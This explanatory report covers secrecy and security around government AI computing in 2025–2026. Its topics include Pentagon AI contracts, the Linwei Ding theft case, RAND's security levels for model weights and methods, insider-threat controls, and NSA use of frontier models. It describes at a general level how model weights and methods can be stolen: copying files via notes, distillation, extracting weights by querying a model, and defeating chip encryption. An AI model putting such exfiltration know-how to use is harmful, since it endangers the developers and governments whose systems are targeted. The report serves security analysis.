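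A second lawsuit produced more information. In July 2025 the Pentagon had announced AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained, many of them heavily redacted. The papers are much more specific than the official announcements. They show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including "warfighting" and military intelligence, and that all four contracts provide for the Pentagon and the company to share information with each other.

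One OpenAI document described models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI and the Pentagon said that the document was a draft and that the final contract didn't contain the phrase. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such models, but weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply them.

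The February 2026 agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but its text is entirely blacked out. Other requesters have received even less. The Air Force answered one request about a small generative AI contract with pages of redactions, published in 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*.

Judges sometimes reject standard justifications for withholding documents. In September 2025, one found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had used identical wording for every document it withheld on national security grounds, without explaining the specific harm (Department of Justice's *Project Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI*, 2025). But requesters have to know what to ask for. The Intercept could request the AI contracts because the Pentagon had announced them. Someone who has never heard of a site could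 only request its contract by guessing.

### Does secrecy hide waste?

Critics argue that these rules protect bad managers as well as real secrets. *The Pentagon's New Stealth Bookkeeping*, from POGO, a group that investigates government waste, accused the Pentagon of seeking future secrecy to excuse its past sloppy accounting. The Pentagon failed each of its first seven full audits, from 2018 to 2024, so its secret accounts may be no more reliable than its public ones.

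The A-12, a stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers, is the usual example of a secret program going wrong. The Navy developed it as a special access program, and in 1988 signed a contract with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics that capped the price at about $4.8 billion. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the program was going well. Within weeks, the contractors revealed that they would exceed the cap and miss the date for the first flight. A Navy inquiry found that cost analysts had predicted the overrun, but managers had preferred more optimistic forecasts. Cheney canceled the plane in January 1991, after the government had paid the contractors about $2.7 billion without receiving any aircraft.

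Secrecy then made it hard to settle who was to blame. The contractors said the government had withheld knowledge from earlier stealth programs that would have helped them. If so, compartmentalization had kept people on one secret program from using what others had learned on another. The courts couldn't test the claim without exposing military secrets, and in 2011 the Supreme Court declined to settle it. The dispute ended in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

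Defenders of the system reply that cleared people still oversee these programs. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the Pentagon's comptroller leads their budget reviews and a separate office provides independent cost estimates. Inspectors general and the congressional committees also have access. Cleared Senate staff, not reporters, uncovered the true cost of the spy satellite headquarters. Many aircraft programs without special secrecy have also run far over budget, so secrecy did not necessarily cause the A-12's failure.

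But few people do this oversight. On each defense or intelligence committee, one staff member from each party may have access to all the non-waived programs in its jurisdiction. Legislators' personal staff get no access, and GAO's auditors need approval for each project. The two staff members who heard about a secret AI site would also have to cover secret aircraft, satellites and missiles, and might know little about AI. The A-12's analysts had access and noticed the problem, but when their managers ignored them, they couldn't take their figures to the press. Oversight by cleared staff can work, but it depends heavily on a few busy people asking the right question and their superiors listening.

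### China's rules

Chinese officials have fewer people to notify. The government publishes one main figure for defense spending, with little detail. The 2024 figure was about $230 billion, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated actual spending at $314 billion. China's legislature doesn't investigate secret programs in public, and the ruling party controls the press. Citizens can request government records, but agencies may refuse by citing broad state secrecy and security grounds. A revised secrecy law that took effect in 2024 also protects "work secrets", information that isn't a state secret but could cause harm if released. The national intelligence law requires companies and citizens to support intelligence work, so an agency could demand a data center owner's silence without negotiating a nondisclosure agreement.

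Chinese agencies still advertise many purchases because they want competing bids. Researchers at Georgetown University found 343 AI contracts in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, and C4ADS used similar public records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to universities. Most of these orders were small and routine. The government could instead assign the work on a billion-dollar secret site to a state-owned company and publish nothing.

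## Espionage against AI developers and the security practices meant to stop it

Budget rules and nondisclosure agreements limit what journalists and neighbors can learn about a secret site. A foreign intelligence service can get around these limits by recruiting someone inside the program or breaking into its computers. AI companies already face this threat, and a government project that drew on those companies would inherit many of their staff and habits.

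### The Google files

The best-documented theft from an AI company required little more than a notes app. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on systems that link thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. According to The Wire China, which covered his trial, he copied text and screenshots from confidential pages into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. He began in May 2022, the month he first spoke to a Beijing startup that wanted a chief technology officer. He uploaded more than 14,000 pages in all.

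More than 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The trade secrets in the case did not include any model's weights.

In November 2023, while still employed by Google, Ding told investors from a stage in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system. Prosecutors said he had also set up an email account in the name of a Google vice president so that he could act as his own reference. While he was in China, an intern in California swiped Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

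Google almost caught Ding in early December, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator called him, unaware that he was in China. Ding said he wasn't looking for another job and signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case. Later that month, somebody outside the company told Google about the presentation in Beijing. Google locked his laptop, and the FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to China on a one-way ticket.

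In January 2026 a jury took less than three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to any Chinese official. The evidence suggested only that Ding came to want "to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

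In September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day short of a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Both sides are appealing. In October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and MiraclePlus, the startup program that hosted his presentation (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). MiraclePlus denies investing in the company.

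The case is strong evidence that one employee could take thousands of confidential pages from a rich, technically skilled company and go unnoticed for over a year. Prosecutors never showed that Ding had passed the files to anyone, so the case is weak evidence about Chinese intelligence.

### Other breaches, and the claim about all the labs

There are few other confirmed cases. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work in early 2023, and had taken details of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff but not the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

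Some model weights have also leaked. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked an early Mistral model. Neither leak seems to have required a break-in, because the companies had already given the files to outsiders.

Harris and Harris go much further, claiming that spies have "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading labs. Their claim rests largely on anonymous interviews, and no court has tested it. The Ding case makes it more plausible, because a careful spy would have been harder to catch than Ding, who advertised on stage, but weak security shows only that a spy could get in.

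### What a spy would want

A rival can use stolen model weights sooner than any of a project's other secrets, but weights are also the easiest to guard because they are stored in one very large file. If the network limits outbound traffic to one megabit per second, copying out a one-terabyte file takes about three months. A ten-kilobyte memo describing a new training method would take less than a tenth of a second.

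Methods are much harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, defines them broadly, from the design of a model to tricks that make a finished one run faster. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method can therefore greatly reduce the hardware a well-equipped rival needs, for several generations of models.

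Some methods leak more easily than others. A short idea is easier to steal than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, and a method that hundreds of engineers use every day is more exposed than one that three people know. Outsiders can also infer some methods from how a product behaves. The most valuable methods aren't always the hardest to steal. Experts at a RAND workshop thought someone could have given away the central idea of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a chat at a party.

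Chip and data center designs fall in between. They fill thousands of pages, so a thief needs to copy files, but builders and suppliers must have parts of them. A site plan could also help a saboteur. The designs may be worth less without the people who wrote them. An expert witness for Ding found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the documents he took. The defense was paying the witness, which may have influenced his view, but chip designers do rely on a lot of unwritten experience.

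### RAND's five levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for model weights, based on the kind of attacker each should stop. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later found 44 ways to steal methods and set out five matching levels. The last column of the table describes their protections.

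| Level | Attack it should stop | Attacker's resources, at most | What it takes to protect methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, days, $1,000 | Basic security |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, weeks, $10,000 | Normal good practice in industry |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, months, $1 million | Classified data, monitoring of insiders, divided networks, supplier checks |
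| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on travel and communication |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Stricter versions of the same, probably with government help |

A secret government AI project would be an obvious target for a level 5 attack. While hackers probed the network, other officers could recruit an employee, tamper with equipment on its way to the site, or measure electrical signals leaking from the building.

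AI companies don't publish where they stand on this scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have the protections at levels 1 and 2, and could begin work on level 3 now. This is an informed guess, since they didn't inspect any companies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard was not meant to stop either state programs that specifically targeted the company or the most sophisticated insiders. By that description, Anthropic was at about level 3, without some of the protection against insiders.

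Level 5 is still mostly a plan. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with AI companies and government partners, aims only to "plausibly" thwart such attacks. The first version, from May 2026, covers measures that take years to prepare, such as building facilities and buying trustworthy hardware. A government that wanted this protection would have to design it into the site from the start, because shielding and secure wiring are hard to add to a finished building.

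### Vetting and polygraphs

Before people join a classified program, investigators look into their finances, criminal records and foreign contacts, and may interview their friends and relatives. This vetting can take months or years, and it works best against people who already have something to hide. Ding might well have passed when Google hired him, three years before he began copying files, because investigators couldn't have predicted then that a recruiter would find him a job in Beijing. Repeated checks would have had a better chance of catching him.

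Some agencies also use polygraphs, which record breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, worked through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people fail, eight of the ten spies pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying.

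AI might improve the test. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, Mulligan (2026) cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory by watching their faces. If it kept that accuracy with the same 10,000 employees, it would catch nearly all the spies and wrongly accuse about 200 other people. An agency could investigate 200 people. But Mulligan expects the system to do worse outside the laboratory, and trained spies would practice against it.

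### Compartments and sealed rooms

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartments the central principle for protecting methods. Compartments reduce both the number of people who understand a method and the number of computers that hold it.

Compartments protect less against a spy in a senior job, as the Fuchs case showed. Training a model involves many choices that affect one another, so the people who lead the work need to know most of them. Compartments also keep experts from correcting one another. If one team changes the training data and another sees the model get worse at mathematics, neither may be able to explain why on its own. In an open laboratory, the two teams might find the cause by talking to each other. Szilard made much the same complaint about the Manhattan Project. No one has measured how much compartments hinder AI research.

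A SCIF protects the work with guards and heavy walls, and staff leave their phones, cameras and fitness trackers outside. Some SCIFs also have shielding to keep electrical signals from escaping. But staff can still remember what they read, and guards may not search bags very carefully. Jack Teixeira, a young Air National Guardsman, worked in a SCIF in Massachusetts. In 2022 he began sharing classified intelligence with an online chat group, at first by typing out what he had read and later by photographing documents he had taken home. His supervisors had seen him taking notes and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

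Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that level 5 doesn't require a whole company to work in a SCIF, because most employees never need to read a frontier model's weights directly. That makes the burden of protecting weights more tolerable. RAND's 2026 report, which Nevo co-wrote, acknowledges that protecting methods restricts far more people's daily work, because methods are spread across code, documents and conversations.

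Fortifications attract attention, so a program trying to hide its existence might have to choose between the best protection for its content and an ordinary-looking warehouse with ordinary locks.

### Isolated networks

An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to the internet, so a hacker abroad can't log in directly. But staff still have to bring in software updates and training data, and take results out. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, reached the isolated network of an Iranian uranium plant around 2009, probably on a USB drive, and damaged the plant's centrifuges.

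Isolation also makes a model less useful, but outsiders who can send it questions can learn from the answers. In distillation, a rival trains its own model to imitate another model's outputs, which copies much of that model's behavior without stealing the weights file. Researchers have also recovered part of an OpenAI model's weights just by querying it. Nevo said in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its secrets. An intelligence agency could avoid much of this risk by letting only its own analysts use the model, on a closed network.

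### What the NSA changed after Snowden

Snowden was a system administrator, so he could reach a huge range of files and copy them without arousing suspicion. Anne Neuberger, who became the NSA's chief risk officer after his leaks, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". The agency began requiring two authorized people to approve risky tasks and decisions about sensitive data. It also monitored staff for unusual behavior and ordered independent audits.

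These changes were sensible, but the NSA was slow to carry them all out. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had still not effectively reduced the number of people with special access to its systems. That August the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking secret documents home for about 20 years, including the three years since Snowden's leaks.

Two-person approval forces a spy to deceive or recruit a colleague. This is a real obstacle, but colleagues tend to trust each other, and someone who approves fifty requests a day may stop reading them. Ding's intern swiped Ding's badge for him without knowing why he was away. She told the court that employees commonly did this for one another after Google required them to return to the office. An AI company would also have to decide which actions need a second person. Copying the weights clearly needs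 one, but requiring one for every experiment would make research very slow.

Monitoring is often more useful for finding a leaker than for preventing the leak. In 2017 Reality Winner, another NSA contractor, printed a secret report and mailed it to The Intercept. Investigators found that only six people had printed the report and that Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer. They arrested her within days, but the publication already had the report.

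The volume of Google's logs makes it hard to notice a theft earlier. Each day, its system recorded about three trillion pieces of information on employees' activity, and software tracked six million uploads and downloads. If a filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those transfers, investigators would have 600 false alarms a day. Ding's method also removed the authors' names and folder labels that the filter looked for.

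Google had enough information to catch him, since his laptop was connecting from China while his badge was opening doors in California, but no one had set up a check that compared the two. A former Pentagon intelligence official called the company's work on insider threats "horrific", which seems fair given that Google runs some of the world's best search software.

### Suppliers and shared buildings

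An attacker who can't get into a site may be able to alter something the site will buy. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers, including several US government agencies, had downloaded the update, and the spies then chose which of them to exploit.

To guard against this, a project can trace where each component came from, test samples and buy from suppliers it trusts. But nobody can examine all of the billions of transistors on a chip, and American data centers depend on some Chinese parts. Supplier checks also conflict with secrecy, because investigators have to ask questions to find out who made a power supply, and the factory then knows that the buyer has unusual security concerns.

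Renting part of a commercial data center creates a similar conflict. It hides the project among ordinary customers, but the landlord's technicians have access to the machines and may control the software that runs them. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China were helping maintain cloud systems for the Defense Department. Americans with clearances, called digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands, but many lacked the skill to recognize harmful ones. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data. Microsoft stopped the practice after the report.

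Some newer chips can encrypt data while working on it, so that the company renting them out can't read it. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this kind of protection with less than $1,000 of equipment. A project with valuable weights would therefore still have reason to use its own locked rooms and cleared technicians, which would remove some of the anonymity that made renting attractive.

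### The price in talent

Strict vetting would exclude many of the best AI researchers. In 2022, 38% of top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than the 37% who had taken theirs in the United States, according to the think tank MacroPolo, which counted roughly the top 20% of researchers. AI Frontiers cites MacroPolo's worldwide figure of nearly half, which includes people who work in China. Many of the Chinese researchers have relatives in China whom its security services could threaten, and American investigators can't easily check records there.

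A ban on people born in China would have kept Ding out, but it would also have excluded thousands of researchers who have stolen nothing. Screening by birthplace also wouldn't have stopped most of the known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, who were born in the United States. Broad suspicion has backfired before. In the 1950s the US government drove out Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist trained in America, and he later led China's missile program. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ended in 2022, led to a series of prosecutions of academics, most of which failed.

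People who could get a clearance might not want the job. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. Scientists moved to Los Alamos during a world war, when no private company was offering them a fortune for similar work. A government could match some of the pay, but it would also ask recruits to give up publishing, much of their foreign travel and the freedom to talk about their work.

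Loose security also has a drawback, since a rival can steal the results and benefit from the expensive research. For a project that is only a few months ahead, speed may matter more than secrecy, much as Groves judged when he cleared Oppenheimer. Secrecy becomes more valuable if the project has a method that rivals are unlikely to find for years. RAND's researchers leave this choice to each organization, and suggest that an organization might protect its weights at level 4 but its methods only at level 2.

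### How AI changes human spying

Mulligan, a RAND researcher who worked for the CIA from 2008 to 2014, argues that AI will make human spies more valuable. As more countries get good satellite images and AI tools for analyzing intercepted messages, those sources will give each country less of an advantage. Some secrets will also stay out of hackers' reach, such as files on isolated networks and leaders' intentions. If he is right, a project that protects its network well will push its rivals toward recruiting its staff.

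Mulligan expects some AI workers to have a less familiar motive for spying than money or ideology, because many of them have doubts about their own work. He suggests that American intelligence officers tell foreign researchers who fear AI could destroy humanity that only the United States will develop it carefully. A foreign officer could tell a worried American engineer that no single country should have such power, which is close to the reason Theodore Hall gave for helping the Soviet Union.

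AI could also help recruiters persuade their targets. Mulligan imagines a model that studies a target's social media posts and secret reports about the target, then advises an officer on what to say, what to wear and which objections to expect. In some narrow settings, AI models already persuade people about as well as humans do.

Counterintelligence officers also get new tools: cameras and small drones that can follow a suspected spy around the clock, and software that can search months of recordings for a meeting nobody noticed at the time. But the software can't easily tell a spy who drops a paper cup with a memory card inside from the many people who litter. Security services would have to concentrate on people they already suspect, so a spy with a convincing ordinary job would be safer than one posing as a diplomat.

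A government could also use AI to hide its secrets among false ones. Mulligan gives the example of a country that generates ten fake telephone calls for every real call of intelligence value. Eavesdroppers would then need an insider to tell them which calls were real.

Mulligan is mainly advising the CIA, and he makes few claims about current operations. He also has a professional interest in the future of human spying. His case is still persuasive for the most tightly guarded AI projects, because a researcher who understands a training method can describe it to a foreign officer without copying any files. American spies may not be ready to take advantage of this. Mulligan doubts that every CIA case officer would recognize a valuable AI secret, so he wants them all to have basic training in AI.

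## What has become public about classified AI computing in 2025 and 2026

Foreign intelligence services have not published what they know about American classified AI computing. It is easier to trace what the public has learned, because unnamed officials, companies and the agencies themselves disclosed a good deal in 2025 and 2026. Besides the contract papers that Biddle obtained through a records lawsuit, the main disclosures were these:

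| Program | Who made it public | When | Not public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model | Unnamed sources, through Axios | Less than three weeks after the model's release | What the NSA does with it |
| $9 billion for spy agencies' AI chips | Unnamed officials, through the New York Times | Before Congress had voted on it | Whether Congress paid, and where the chips would go |
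| Weaknesses in internet encryption | Unnamed sources, the NSA and the companies | Several months after the first private talks | Which algorithms, and whether research paused |
| Pentagon's "AI Arsenal" | The Pentagon, in its budget papers | Before Congress had voted on it | Most sites and uses |
| Amazon's $50 billion for government computing | Amazon | Before construction began | How much is for secret work |
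| CoreWeave and Leidos's classified AI cloud | The two companies | July 2026 | Its size and its customers |

Like the earlier table of hidden programs, this one leaves out anything that is still secret.

### The $9 billion request

On May 22, 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced AI chips for the spy agencies. The story, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), relied on unnamed current and former officials, who said a chip shortage was making it hard for the CIA, the NSA and other agencies to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchip", which combines AI chips with a general-purpose processor and requires liquid cooling. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion,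 but the administration was already moving $800 million from other purposes to get some computing power sooner.

At the rate estimated for the billion-dollar site, $9 billion would buy about 270,000 H100-equivalents, with about 235 MW of power for computing equipment. The $800 million would buy about 24,000. Both H100-equivalent estimates are probably too high because secure buildings cost extra. Nobody has disclosed how the money would be divided among chips, construction and rent.

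Nobody has published the date of the White House's approval either, so it's unclear how long the request stayed secret, but it became public long before anyone could have installed the chips. The officials' motives are also unknown. Some may have wanted the request made public, since publicity about a shortage puts pressure on Congress to pay.

Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, complained that deliberations had been "leaked to reporters" and called the claims unverified, but he did not deny that the request existed. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic also declined, because the work was classified.

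Four days later, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), publicly cited the Times story about the secret request in a letter to the leaders of Congress. He urged them to secure a ready supply of chips, data centers, power and technical staff for the government, comparing this supply to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this, because the agencies couldn't run its newest models without the chips.

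It is not publicly known whether Congress provided the $9 billion for chips. In June, the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, much of it to cover the war with Iran and rebuild stocks of munitions. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, found nothing in the request specifically for the AI software that the president had ordered agencies to adopt. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no details. That item could include some of the chip money, but not all of it. Lackey's employer sells such software to the military, but anyone can check the figures.

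The published intelligence totals don't show whether Congress approved the chip purchase. According to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, national and military intelligence programs together received $109.1 billion for fiscal 2026, and the agencies requested $132 billion for 2027. The requested increase of almost $23 billion could easily cover the chips, but it could also pay for satellites or salaries. If Congress approved the purchase, the decision is probably in a classified annex.

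### The larger request in the open budget

On the same day that the Times revealed the secret request, DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's published budget papers contained a request more than three times as large, for $29.5 billion to build an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers and secure data centers. An official called it an investment in "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure" (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*).

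Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, had already reported on May 7 that it had found a total of $46 billion for AI infrastructure in the Pentagon's budget papers. The total comprised the $29.5 billion for supercomputers and chips, $12.3 billion for building and modernizing data centers, including protected rooms for secret data, and $4.2 billion for equipment such as modular data centers, cables and encryption devices. The agency also found $2.4 billion for classified programs of "AI deterrence". That budget line showed that these programs exist and what they cost, but almost nothing about their content.

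At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the Pentagon's two largest items would pay for roughly one gigawatt of computing equipment, more than OpenAI's campus at Abilene has. The real figure could differ a lot, because some of the money would go into existing buildings, and rooms for secret work are expensive. Still, a foreign analyst could estimate the size of the American military's planned AI computing from published figures alone.

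The Pentagon may not get the $46 billion. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the money is in a separate $350 billion package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. House appropriators called that approach "risky and uncoordinated", and Lackey reports that leading Republicans had little enthusiasm for another such package. The Pentagon had to explain its plan in public to have any chance of winning the votes. It could probably have hidden a single billion-dollar site in a classified budget line, but $46 billion exceeds the entire 2026 military intelligence budget.

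The Army has been just as open about leasing its land. In November 2026, it invited developers to build commercial data centers on leased land at nine named sites, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, reports that the Army will reject any proposal that doesn't include a power plant. A data center on a base with its own electricity would be a convenient place for a secret tenant later, though the announcement doesn't show that the military would use the computers.

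### Why the agencies depend on companies

The NSA once had a supercomputer developed at Oak Ridge for its own codebreaking. It has less choice with AI, because private companies develop the best models and design the chips that run them. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, so an agency that builds its own site may find within a year or two that the newest models run poorly there. This had already happened by May 2026. The agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for buildings that could power and cool the current chips.

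The agencies ran most of their classified AI models on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Classified networks run in separate buildings, and Amazon can't quickly convert a commercial data center to secret use, so the agencies would have faced a long wait for more computing power even if Congress had paid for it at once. They could have worked on some problems on unclassified networks, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets.

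Lehane gives one case in which the government already had the hardware. Los Alamos had a supercomputer called Venado, so its researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model on it securely when the model became available. The laboratory announced this itself in August 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, has also been open about its plans for a classified cloud.

Companies have even more reason to publicize such work, because they want investors, staff and more customers. American suppliers of secret computing put out press releases, whereas the managers of the Shenzhen chip project gave engineers false names. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the US government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts, which matches what $50 billion buys at Epoch's rate. The plan covers both classified and unclassified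 government clouds, and Amazon didn't say how much of the new capacity would be for top secret work. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced that they would run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centers accredited as SCIFs.

These announcements show the general size and timing of the government's purchases, but little about what the agencies do with the computers. The leaked story was more damaging in one respect, because foreign governments learned from it that American spies were having trouble using the latest ChatGPT on their secret networks, and why. They also learned that Amazon's cloud was the most useful place to attack. An intelligence service that knows which chips an agency has can work out which models the agency can run, and roughly when that will change.

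So far, most of the known plans involve running models that companies have already trained. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was also discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. A model can repeat parts of its training data, so the government would have to guard the weights of such a model as closely as the data. Company engineers would need clearances to work on it. The plan became public before anyone had announced a site.

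### Which models the NSA uses

In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model, at first limiting it to about 40 organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic named only 12 of the organizations. On April 19, Axios reported that the NSA was one of the unnamed ones. Two sources told Axios that the NSA used Mythos, and a third said that other intelligence agencies did too, according to Katz (2026), who relays the report in *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning*.

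The news was awkward because the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told its contractors to stop doing business with the company. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The dispute may explain why the secret came out so fast, since people on both sides had something to gain by telling reporters that an agency was using a banned company's model.

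In May, officials told the Times that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorized the NSA to keep using Mythos. They also described the terms of a classified contract that the two sides had not yet finished, including a provision to keep the model away from Americans' data. They did not disclose what the NSA was using Mythos for. Other organizations mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, but the NSA also breaks into foreign systems.

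By August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had said at a public event that the agency wanted access to all AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Kosiba would not name the companies or models in use, or say whether the NSA had seen any unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. He was discussing a program that President Trump created by executive order in June, which lets developers give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models. The order makes participation voluntary and rules out any licensing requirement.

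A news report in September said the NSA was spending billions of dollars on testing models. That would be a very large program, but the amount doesn't show how much went to chips rather than to staff or payments to the developers.

The tests may also have been less voluntary than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei doesn't name the models or his sources, so these claims need confirmation. If they are right, the government announced the testing program and its purpose but concealed how much power it had over the companies.

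### The encryption discoveries

The best-kept secret of 2026, among those now known, lasted for months and didn't require a new building. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA was alarmed, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

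On December 2, the NSA publicly urged a faster move to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the Times cited people familiar with the matter, and the NSA had made the request some weeks earlier.

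Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries and the names of the algorithms. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that a British official had already confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery, so the companies are not the only source for the claim.

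The statement doesn't mention a request to pause. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that they were still running tests. One sentence is weak evidence for that, because a company could make the same argument while pausing part of its work, and VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the labs complied. The companies also said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", so they may have agreed with the government to leave out the request.

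Part of this disclosure was deliberate. The government could not get banks and software companies to replace their encryption without giving them a reason, so it had to reveal some of the secret to protect them. Beyond that, the leaks mainly revealed the NSA's role. The methods and the affected algorithms, which an attacker would most want to know, had not become public by December 6.

The case also shows why a government might want to hide computing power. VandeHei reports that the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. An intelligence agency that had the method and a large cluster might be able to break the encryption. Outsiders who saw the cluster wouldn't know it was being used for this.

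### The data center under the East Wing

The public knows a lot about the government's demand for AI chips but little about where the chips will go, so people have started to guess. One popular theory is that the government is building an AI data center under the East Wing of the White House.

In October 2025, President Trump had the East Wing of the White House demolished to make room for a ballroom. The wing dated from 1942 and stood above a wartime bunker. When a preservation group sued to stop the work, government lawyers argued that a halt would harm national security and offered to explain the classified details to the judge in private. Trump later told reporters that the military was building a large complex under the ballroom. The construction and its security purpose are therefore public, but the government has not said exactly what will be inside.

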